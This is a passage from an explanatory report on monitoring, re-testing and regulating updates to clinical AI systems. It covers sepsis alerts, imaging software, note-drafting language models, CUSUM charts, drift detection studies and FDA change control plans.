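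A rule about modified systems works only if someone recognises the modification. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, from a British programme that tests ways of regulating medical AI, warns that retraining or a change in system integration can affect clinical output in ways not immediately apparent, because the product's intended purpose may stay the same.

Two cases described by the Royal College of Radiologists show how large such effects can be. In the first, a breast screening site installed a routine upgrade to its mammography software, which altered the contrast and processing of the images. The AI that read the images stayed the same, but its recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought recalls back to the expected level while sensitivity stayed high.

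In the second case, the AI itself changed. After an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans, staff noticed differences in its results and audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. The comparison alone can't establish which version was right, but it shows that evidence about the old version did not apply to the new one. In both cases, staff found the problem only after the update, although a comparison beforehand could have revealed it.

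Two other papers list more changes that call for a test. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends that pathology laboratories assess every change in scanner, staining, workflow, software or model, and revalidate the AI where the assessment warrants it. *A Clinical-Operational Framework for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in Infection Risk Management* (Rodriguez Bobadilla, Bobadilla Ocampo and Bobadilla Ocampo, 2026) requires a new technical evaluation when a model's variables, thresholds, architecture or target population change. Neither paper specifies exactly which test each change needs, and neither tests its framework in a hospital.

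The choice of test depends on what has changed. A hospital can check new software on a reference set, a fixed set of cases with known answers that it keeps out of development and uses to compare versions. The reference set is much less useful when the scanner or the patients change, because its cases come from the old scanner and the old patients, so the hospital then needs new data. After a change in staffing, it has to watch people using the output. The table lists the checks from quickest to most demanding.

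| Change | Suggested test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Recalculate sensitivity and the number of alerts from stored scores | Source for the need to test (Rodriguez Bobadilla and colleagues); method inferred |
| Prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) | Run the old and new prompts on the reference set and compare the scores | Source (Shah and colleagues) |
| Retrieved documents (texts a language model looks up before answering) | Run reference cases on the affected topics and a sample of others | Inference |
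| New guideline | Update the reference answers, run the set again and look for outdated advice | Inference |
| Model version | Run both versions on the same cases, then run the new one silently for a short time | Source for the comparison (Royal College of Radiologists); silent run inferred |
| Record template | Check that every input still arrives in the right field and unit, then compare scores before and after | Inference |
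| Laboratory method | Test the same samples by both methods and compare the resulting scores | Source for the need to assess tissue staining (Yousef and colleagues); blood tests and method inferred |
| Scanner or its software | Compare flag rates before and after, recalibrate the threshold if necessary and check sensitivity | Source (Royal College of Radiologists) |
| Staffing | Watch new staff use the output, including practice cases where it is wrong | Inference |
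| New site or patient group | Repeat the local evaluation, including silent running | Source for new sites (Youssef and colleagues); patient groups inferred |

Some changes call for restricting the software's use as well as testing it. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a fictional emergency department whose software moves urgent brain scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The software is approved only for adults. A child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours because the radiographer assumes the software will flag the scan. The department continues to use the software for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

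Hospitals should also avoid making several changes at once where they can. If a new scanner and a new model arrive in the same week, an audit may reveal a fall in sensitivity without showing which of them caused it.

### When a provider changes the language model

Many products built on language models send text to a company such as OpenAI or Google, which runs the model and returns an answer. Each request specifies a model, but the company can retire that model, redirect requests to another one or change how it runs. A hospital may therefore be using a different system from the one it tested, even though neither the hospital nor the product's maker has changed anything.

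*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well an audit result holds up after such changes. It tested the fairness of language models that read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations. Each model judged every combination 25 times, for 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini audited four models in September 2025, tested the only one still available along with newer models a year later, and ran a third round five weeks after that. The whole study used 248,400 requests.

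Providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service that Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. The prompts were identical in both years, but the model's preferences had changed. It gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The nine effects together differed significantly between the years (p = 0.005), though no individual effect did under the strictest test. The study can't establish why GPT-4.1 changed, and the 2025 records don't include the provider's statement of which model had answered.

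The newer models also favoured elite universities, but to different degrees. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap in the amount given to funded founders shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who received funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly disappeared.

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents of six companies. The companies promised zero to six months' notice before retiring a standard model, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for a model in the study but gave three. A model's output can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI states that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can have this effect. In October 2026, Google began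 sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It announced this in a changelog, but the switch was not apparent from the answers.

Facchini derives four routines from these results:

- Choose a dated version that is meant to stay the same, if the provider has one, and log the model behind every answer.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the system's technical fingerprint as a trigger for a new audit.
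- Audit the decision itself as well as the amount.
- Record the prompt, its version and the scoring rules, so that a change in the test does not look like a change in the model.

Three of these routines apply to clinical products with little change. The routine about decisions and amounts needs adapting. A triage system might refer fewer patients than before while giving those it refers the same urgency scores, so a hospital should measure both the number of referrals and the scores.

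A shift in investment preferences can't be used to estimate how often a drafting system will omit an allergy. Averages over thousands of requests can also look stable while a rare, dangerous error becomes more common. Facchini's suggestion of auditing whole families of models is less useful for clinical safety. It rests on the finding that the preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the basic pitch. Clinical errors may not persist in this way, because a new model can correct old mistakes and introduce others.

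Facchini prefers audits triggered by model changes to audits at fixed intervals. The results for GPT-4.1 are a good reason to do both, because its answers changed without a new model name or an announcement. A hospital that waited for a notice would have had no reason to test again until October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

### Testing each version before release

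Hyperscribe's developers test their own changes to the note-drafting system, a Canvas Medical product, before those changes reach clinicians. Shah and colleagues list GPT-4.1 among the models that run it during consultations, so updates from model providers matter to Hyperscribe too.

The team first built a reference set of 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. For each case, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five drafts, chose the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria for a good note. An AI judge then scored each clinician's best and worst drafts three times each. The team accepted the criteria only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest score. Twenty clinicians produced the 1,646 accepted sets of criteria.

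Every candidate version then wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's, and the AI judge scored them all. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and data formats, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer language models, and its median was 94.7%. Its lower quartile was 81%, compared with 50% to 58% in the earlier versions. Updating the models apparently mattered more than months of work on prompts. The team also used the test to try sending simple steps to smaller models, which cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% while the median score stayed at about 95%.

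Building the set took 919 clinician hours, or about 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. Each later version cost about $3,600 in computing. Most of the expense therefore comes once, and the maker bears it instead of each hospital.

The method has gaps as a safety test. Shah and colleagues compare versions with one another but report no minimum score and no list of errors that would block a release. A note could score 95% and still omit a serious allergy if the criteria gave it little weight. A hazard-based framework would add a rule that certain errors block a release regardless of the median score. The clinicians also found treatment plans, where mistakes can do the most harm, especially hard to turn into criteria. Only 4.4% of the cases were high-acuity, and all the real cases came from 168 patients. Canvas Medical funded the work and employs or contracts several of the authors.

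A maker that tests every version before release still needs reports from the clinic. Users' comments exposed problems that the reference set did not. One clinician reported that the system had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The team rewrote the relevant prompt and changed its speech-recognition provider, after which only two more comments mentioned confusion between speakers. Users also complained about the pause and stop buttons, which a test on stored transcripts can't assess. The paper gives the contamination of one patient's data with another's, which had no clear cause, as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation.

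### Harm between audits, hidden changes and slow updates

If the tool's performance falls between quarterly audits, patients can be harmed before the hospital finds out. In the sepsis example, the tool misses nine extra cases on average before the next audit, even if that audit detects the fall. The hospital could audit every month, but with only 60 septic patients in each audit, it would often fail to detect the fall. Continuous monitoring has the same limit because it doesn't increase the rate at which confirmed sepsis cases accumulate.

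Figures that need no confirmed diagnosis are available sooner. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests watching two of them between full audits: the share of scans that the software flags and the time it takes to report them. A count of recalls was enough to expose the mammography problem. Such counts, or control charts, which plot results over time against set limits, can supplement scheduled audits. They work best for detecting sudden, large changes. They may miss a slow decline in sensitivity if the number of alerts stays about the same, and a scheduled audit is still necessary in that case.

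Change-based tests have a different weakness, which is that they miss changes nobody knows about. Buyers can reduce this problem with contracts that require the maker to announce updates, pass on notices from model providers and record the model version with every output. The Royal College of Radiologists gives departments a list of questions for suppliers, including how they communicate updates and whether they test performance again afterwards. A hospital could also run the same few reference cases through the system every night and compare the answers with stored ones. This would reveal many changes to an image reader, which normally gives the same answer to the same scan. It works less well for language models, whose answers vary between runs, so the hospital would have to repeat each case several times and look for a shift in the scores. A small nightly set will also miss changes that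 affect only rare cases. The scheduled audit is the fallback for those changes, though it may need many cases to find them.

Testing can also delay improvements. If Canvas Medical had held back its fifth version for three months of silent running, clinicians would have spent those months correcting worse drafts. In the sepsis example, suppose an update would raise sensitivity from 80% to 85% and thus catch three more patients a month. Delaying it for two months of silent running would mean six missed cases. A faulty update that lowered sensitivity to 70% and went unnoticed for three months would mean 18. If silent running reliably caught such faults, it would prevent more missed cases than it caused only if more than one update in four was faulty. A one-week check on a reference set would cause less than one missed case. If it caught the same faults, it would be worthwhile even if only one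 update in 25 was faulty.

Few hospitals know how often updates go wrong, and a quick check will miss some faults that silent running would find, but the calculation still supports matching the test to the change. Yousef and colleagues likewise ask for an impact assessment first and revalidation only where warranted. They also want every update to have a plan for returning to the previous version. A hospital can then release a low-risk update after a short test and reverse it if the first weeks go badly. It can't do this once a provider has shut down the old model, so the maker has to test the replacement while both are available. Makers can save more time by agreeing the tests with the regulator before they write the update, as authorised change plans allow.

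## The case for continuous monitoring with re-evaluation when a signal appears

Supporters of continuous monitoring want hospitals to watch the live system all the time and re-evaluate it when the data show a problem. A scheduled audit takes the same amount of clinicians' time whether or not anything has gone wrong, and it may come months after a problem begins. A system's output can change between audits. Epic's sepsis alerts surged within weeks of the first COVID-19 patients, and a software upgrade tripled an AI mammography reader's recall rate.

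One argument for continuous monitoring is that a computer can count alerts or missing laboratory values with almost no staff time, while a doctor has to read the chart to establish whether an alert was right. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, suggest tracking the easily computed figures continuously and arranging expert review when they shift. Continuous monitoring can also catch changes that nobody announced.

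Dolin and colleagues turn the idea into two statistical tests. The first asks whether the data now come from the same distribution as the baseline data. If they don't, the second asks whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable margin, τ:

baseline performance − current performance > τ

In the example of a hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert, baseline sensitivity is 80% and the floor is 70%, so the tolerated drop, τ, is 10 percentage points. The hospital needs this margin because a test with enough patients will detect differences too small to matter. If sensitivity falls by more than τ, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects more confirmed diagnoses from that group. The proposal covers predictive models but not systems built on language models, and it does not specify how a hospital would get enough confirmed diagnoses.

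*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader framework that Stanford Health Care already uses to monitor its systems. Staff track whether a system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan states what to measure and when to review it. It also states who must act on a change and what that person must do, since otherwise nobody would be obliged to respond.

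### Four kinds of signal

The earliest signals come from the inputs. Vital signs go missing, laboratory results arrive hours late, or a scanner sends images of the wrong body part. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) lists checks that software can run on every scan before a model analyzes it: the type of scan, body part, scanner settings, noise and motion. To detect slower shifts, the software compares recent values, such as patients' ages or lactate results, with those at baseline. These checks don't require a diagnosis, but they can't detect changes in what the values mean, as when COVID-19 weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

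In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) warn against reading too much into charts of how much weight the model gives each variable, which some hospitals may use to fill this gap. A variable's average importance rises when its values move into a range that the model treats as important, even though the variable may have become less useful for predicting the outcome.

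Outputs are almost as quick to monitor. The hospital counts alerts and tracks the spread of risk scores, which exposes sudden faults. But the number of alerts can stay the same while their accuracy falls, for example if the sepsis alert starts missing six more patients a month and also raises six more false alarms.

A hospital can also compare a model's output with that of other models. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a monitor for software that detects brain bleeds. Five independent models analyse the same scan, and their level of agreement with the main model indicates how far the radiologist should trust its result. The monitor needs no access to the main model's internals, so hospitals can use it with closed products they buy. It would miss an error that the main model and all five others make.

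A third kind of signal is what staff do with the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends tracking clusters of overrides, IT tickets, near misses and the time staff take to process a result. For a note-drafting system, the closest equivalent to an override is a correction to the draft. These figures are hard to interpret alone. Overrides may rise because the model has got worse or because new staff distrust it, and they may fall because staff have stopped checking.

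This signal disappears if software works without a clinician. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider software that would report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, which British law currently forbids. A department could no longer audit disagreements between the software and the radiologist, because there would be no radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal.

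Outcomes, such as missed cases, poor calibration and reported harm, are the most relevant signals but usually the slowest, and some take months to appear. Feng and colleagues suggest using a faster substitute where one exists. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts five-day survival.

Treatment can distort outcomes as well. Feng and colleagues give the example of software that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Staff give fluids, the pressure holds, and the warning looks wrong in the record. The better the system and the staff are at preventing harm, the less accurate the system appears. The cleanest solution is to withhold warnings for a random group of patients, but that raises ethical questions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) offers a statistical alternative that compares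 patients with similar recorded characteristics. It works if those characteristics account for doctors' treatment decisions, or if the bias that treatment introduces stays constant over time, but a hospital can seldom be sure that either condition holds.

Harm reports require no statistical analysis, but staff file too few of them. Nash and colleagues note that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise says that user complaints and serious incident reports are unlikely to be enough for generative AI.

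### The cumulative-sum chart

The simplest control charts compare each result separately with limits that chance variation will rarely cross. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive results, so a run of slightly bad weeks can trigger an alarm.

Manufacturers used these charts long before hospitals did. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a version for surgical results. It also cites a closely related test that statisticians applied retrospectively to deaths in children's heart surgery at Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

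The sepsis alert misses 20% of septic patients at baseline, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the miss rate rises to 30%. Each time doctors confirm a case, the chart compares how likely the result would be at the two rates. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 30% as at 20%, so it adds ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405. A detected case is 0.875 times as likely, so it adds ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134. The sum never goes below zero:

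new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + step)

| Septic patient | Result | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Detected | −0.134 | 0.27 |
| 4 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.68 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.08 |
| 6 | Detected | −0.134 | 0.95 |

The sum cannot fall below zero, so a good year does not delay the next alarm. About three detected cases cancel one miss, so the sum tends to rise only if the miss rate is above roughly 25%. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at 4, which ten misses in a row would be enough to reach. When the sum reaches 4, the results since it was last at zero are about 55 times as likely at a 30% miss rate as at 20%.

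A standard approximation gives the average wait for an alarm at level h:

cases before a true alarm ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ average rise per case

cases before a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ average fall per case

At a 30% miss rate, the sum rises by an average of 0.0282 per septic patient. With an alarm threshold of h = 4, the alarm comes after an average of about 107 septic patients, or just under two months. At the baseline miss rate of 20%, the average step is −0.0257, and a false alarm occurs about every 1,930 septic patients, or 32 months. Both average times are somewhat longer in reality, because the formulas ignore how far the sum overshoots the threshold.

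The quarterly audit described earlier is slower because it usually takes more than one attempt to detect the same change. The table accounts for the failed attempts.

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change | Extra missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit, compared with the baseline year | About 10 years | 3.8 months | 23 |
| CUSUM chart, alarm at 4 | 32 months | 1.8 months | 11 |
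| CUSUM chart, alarm at 5.3 | About 10 years | 2.5 months | 15 |

With the same patients as the audit and an equally low false alarm rate, the chart detects the problem sooner. It requires doctors to confirm cases as they occur instead of in one batch at the end of the quarter. Label lag delays all three methods equally.

How quickly monitoring detects a change depends heavily on how soon outcomes are known. Feng and colleagues simulated a chart for software that forecasts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. Every simulated patient supplied a result, whereas only 60 of the 1,000 patients the sepsis alert scores each month have sepsis.

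The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. The hospital measured a miss rate of 20% over a year, but the true rate could plausibly be 23%. In that case, the chart would give a false alarm about every nine months instead of every 32 months. A chart designed to detect a rise to 30% is slow to detect smaller rises. It would take nearly five months on average to detect a rise to 25%.

### The cost of watching everything

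Besides sensitivity, a hospital may want to chart the AI's false alarms, its calibration, and its performance in each ward and age group. Twenty charts like the one above would together raise a false alarm about every seven weeks, assuming they were independent and each covered the same number of cases. Charts that share patients would tend to raise alarms together, so there would be fewer separate investigations. Still, staff who keep finding nothing wrong may begin to ignore the charts, as nurses can with sepsis alerts.

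The hospital could raise the alarm level on every chart to about 6.9. Together, the twenty charts would then produce one false alarm in 32 months, but each would take 3.5 months to detect a real rise to 30%, nearly twice as long as before. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the proportion of alarms that are false, which is less strict when there are several real problems.

Another option is to have fewer charts. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), did this when it chose measures for AI systems that draft clinical notes. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a panel that included clinicians, data scientists and AI officers rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9. A measure went forward only if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility.

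Cutting the number of charts does not help small groups. A chart for the ethnic group with three septic patients a month would take about three years to collect 107 cases.

### Experiments on drift detection

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, so researchers have tried to detect problems from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Kore and colleagues tested this with 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Mississauga, Ontario, from 2016 to 2020, and a model that identifies 14 findings. Their most sensitive detector reduced each image to 512 numbers and combined these with the model's 14 outputs. It then tested whether recent images differed from older ones by more than they would if the images were randomly shuffled between the two groups.

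The detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUROC barely changed. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but a hospital could equally conclude that the drift did little harm. The study can't establish how much harm it did, because software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, possibly with errors, and a decline in one of the 14 findings may not show up in the average.

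The team also created artificial drifts by adding patients of one kind to a sample of 4,000 images. The detector detected the drift when an extra 5% of the sample came from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Such a detector could miss a change among older patients that it would catch among younger ones.

Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the detector detected an increase in male patients only when it reached 40%, and with 500 it missed even the largest increase tested, 50%. A small radiology department might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, so a detector there would lose much of its advantage over a quarterly audit.

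*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined data shifts that harm a model's performance. It used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. The detector compared the model's outputs for different groups of patients, without using the patients' outcomes. A long window can hide a brief shift by diluting it. The detector found no shift when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but a rolling 14-day window found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

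Some of the shifts came with serious losses of accuracy in particular groups. After hospital 2 changed how many BNP tests it ran, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. It fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases when the number of D-dimer tests changed. The detector could show that the data had changed, but finding out who was affected required outcome data for each group.

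The team then simulated retraining the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The paper also reports that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to accept, though the direction of the result is more credible. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have averaged 0.56 or less, yet elsewhere in the study it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the disease groups reported. The simulation also tested when to retrain a model rather than when to re-evaluate it.

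Neither study shows that monitoring prevented harm, because both worked from stored records and no clinician acted on an alarm. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data. There is fairly good evidence that detectors can find some shifts, but much less evidence that hospitals respond in time to help patients.

### From alarm to action

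Suppose the sepsis chart reaches 4 in the second week of March. The hospital should first check the data feed, because this is quick and, as Cardoso and colleagues note, bad input is a common cause of unreliable performance. Staff confirm that every field is arriving on time and in the right unit, and that the software version matches the baseline record. They also check whether the doctors who confirm cases have adopted a broader definition of sepsis, which could raise the miss rate even if the alert has not changed.

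The next step is to find the cause. Feng and colleagues recommend a fishbone diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality improvement that sorts possible causes into branches. For clinical AI, the main branches are changes in how common the condition is, in the inputs, and in the relationship between the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds human factors, such as a confusing display, a heavy workload or poor training. The investigating team will work faster if it already knows what has changed in the hospital, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it subscribe to the mailing lists that announce new policies.

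If patients may be at risk, the hospital shouldn't wait for an explanation before restricting or suspending the system. Yousef and colleagues recommend two thresholds, one for a warning and one for a stop. But suspension has its own risks. A weakened sepsis alert still catches most cases, so it may be safer to leave it on and add nurse screening. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that suspending software that blocks unsafe output or routes urgent cases is also risky, and they want hospitals to verify the fallback before the system goes live.

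The cause of a signal determines which part of the evaluation to repeat. Suppose the laboratory's new software sends lactate results under a different name, so the model treats them as missing. The hospital corrects the name, rescores the last two months of patients and compares the result with the baseline. It then runs the model silently for a few days to confirm that live results are arriving. If the cause is instead a merger that brought in different patients, the hospital has to repeat most of the local evaluation, including the subgroup tests.

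If nobody finds a cause, the alarm may be false. The hospital has to test the alert on new cases to find out, because the cases that triggered the alarm include an unusual number of misses whether or not anything has changed. If the alert meets its original limits on the new cases, the hospital returns it to normal use, resets the chart to zero and records a new baseline. If the alert fails and nobody can repair it, the hospital withdraws it.

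### Why retraining is not the automatic response

The Toronto simulation suggests that retraining can work when a model no longer fits its patients, but Yousef and colleagues regard it as one option to consider after an investigation. If the lactate results have gone missing, for example, a retrained model will learn to predict without them, and its predictions may go wrong again when someone repairs the feed.

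Retraining a model on data from a live system can also introduce errors. When an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model retrained on many such records may start to rate similar patients as low risk. Feng and colleagues describe a related feedback loop in software that directs police patrols. Retraining the software on observed crime kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

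Even when the new data are good, there may be too little to retrain a model safely. A model retrained only on recent patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting), and a complex model can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Feng and colleagues suggest that simple updates are often highly effective in medicine because data accumulate slowly. The simplest update is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks patients. For example, if all of a model's predicted risks are twice as high as they should be, recalibration halves them.

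A retrained model also needs its own evaluation. A hospital that bought the model has to report the fault to the maker and, in the meantime, restrict the model's use or recalibrate it.

### Harmless drift, hidden harm and rare errors

Critics of input monitoring object that much drift is harmless. The Mississauga detector, for instance, raised an alarm over X-rays on which the model apparently performed as well as before. A hospital that fully re-evaluated its model after every such alarm could spend more than it would on scheduled audits. The best response is to follow an input alarm with a small check, such as a review of 50 recent cases, and to reserve the full evaluation for signs of worse performance. A review of 50 cases can reveal a collapse in sensitivity, but not a fall from 80% to 70%.

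Kore and colleagues point out that drift can also make an audit misleading, even when the model is unchanged. Suppose 90% of patients are men, so a hospital reviews the alerts of 90 men and 10 women each month. If 10% of men's alerts and 20% of women's are wrong, the review finds an error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate is 19%, but the hospital will still find 11% if it keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women. With input monitoring, the hospital would see the shift and know to change its sample.

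The opposite problem is more serious, because patients can come to harm while the inputs look normal. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination and would dangerously overestimate them afterwards. If the model doesn't receive patients' vaccination status, its inputs may not reveal the change, however closely the hospital monitors them. The hospital therefore has to confirm outcomes for a regular sample of patients even when the other measures look normal, which amounts to a small scheduled audit within continuous monitoring.

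Label lag, the delay before true outcomes are known, further weakens the case for monitoring because the earliest signals are the least informative. Substitute outcomes that are known sooner help with some models. Others, such as one that predicts cancer five years ahead, may no longer be in use by the time their errors can be measured. The case for monitoring is strongest for systems that handle many patients and whose errors come to light within days.

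Rare, severe errors are the hardest case for monitoring. Suppose a note-drafting system omits a serious allergy from one note in 10,000, and an update raises the rate to three in 10,000. A cumulative-sum chart designed to detect that change, with an alarm threshold of 4, would need about 23,000 notes to signal it. Checking those notes at five minutes each would take a clinician more than 1,900 hours.

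Hospitals therefore need triggers that don't depend on a rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that a single report of serious harm, or the return of a known failure, should prompt a review. A simple rule can also check every output for some errors, for instance by comparing the allergies in a draft with those in the patient's record. But a rule can't find an allergy the patient first mentioned in the consultation. Clinicians could look for such omissions in a random sample, but if they occurred in three of every 10,000 notes, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about three times out of four.

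## The case for agreeing changes and their tests in advance

Scheduled audits and continuous monitoring help a hospital find out when a system needs attention, but they do not set the standard a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. Supporters of advance agreement want the maker and the regulator to set that standard before the system goes on sale, so that the maker can release any update that passes the agreed tests without asking for permission again.

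One benefit of agreeing changes and their tests in advance is that improvements can reach patients sooner. If a regulator took five months to review an update that catches three more septic patients a month, the invented hospital's alert would miss 15 more septic patients in that time than the updated version would. Across 100 similar hospitals, the total would be 1,500.

Agreeing the tests in advance also prevents anyone from moving the limits after seeing the results. A maker that has spent a year on an update wants it to pass. If sensitivity comes out at 69% and the minimum is 70%, someone may suggest leaving out an unusual ward or relying on a different measure. If a useless update has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on any one measure, that chance rises to 23% when the maker can pick the best of five independent measures afterwards.

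### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A plan is optional, but a maker that wants one submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA described the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. A 2022 law then expressly authorised it to accept such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's current recommendations for AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

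A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary for a law firm's clients, sets out what each part should contain. The table applies that account to the sepsis alert, using invented limits.

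| Part of the plan | Possible entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on newer patients up to twice a year, with the same inputs, and send the same version to every hospital |
| Modification protocol: data | Test on patients from at least ten hospitals, kept apart from the training data, with doctors confirming who had sepsis |
| Modification protocol: retraining | Change the model's weights but not its structure; start when 5,000 new confirmed cases are available |
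| Modification protocol: limits | Sensitivity no more than 2 points below the authorised version; false alarms in no more than 15% of patients without sepsis; the same checks by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Modification protocol: release | Tell hospitals what changed, monitor the first three months and restore the old version if sensitivity falls below 70% |
| Impact assessment | Weigh earlier treatment against extra alerts, and explain how the tests would reveal harm to particular groups |

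The plan may cover both automatic and manual updates, and it may allow different versions for different hospitals or patients. But every change must stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk list several examples from the guidance. Under a plan, the maker of a patient monitor could retrain it to reduce false alarms but could not add a new kind of prediction. The maker of a tool that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones if their cameras met a minimum standard, but would need a new submission to add thermal imaging or offer the tool directly to patients.

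When an update is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the team followed the protocol exactly. If both are true, the maker records the change in its own quality system and releases it. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices, which usually requires a new submission. An update that fails its agreed test can't go out under the plan, and a maker that releases it anyway may be breaking the law.

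These rules also stop the maker from quietly rewriting the plan, because most changes to it need a new submission. A maker could still propose generous limits at the start, so the protection depends on how closely the FDA examines them. A fixed limit can also turn out to be wrong. If the sepsis plan allowed false alarms in 15% of patients but nurses ignored the alert at 12%, every update could meet the limit and still be of no use on the wards. The maker would then have to seek authorisation for a stricter plan or hold itself to a tighter limit than the agreed one.

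The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency planned to draft guidance on generative AI within 12 months. The agency also aimed to finalise guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which had been in draft since January 2025.

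Other countries may follow the American model. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under its principles, which resemble the FDA's, limits should be quantitative and clinically meaningful. But the principles are not binding on regulators, and the forum acknowledges that some countries may not accept such plans. A maker that sells worldwide may therefore have permission to release an update in one country while waiting for a review in another. Hospitals in the two countries would then run different versions under the same product name.

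### The European counterpart

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". But for systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the maker had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

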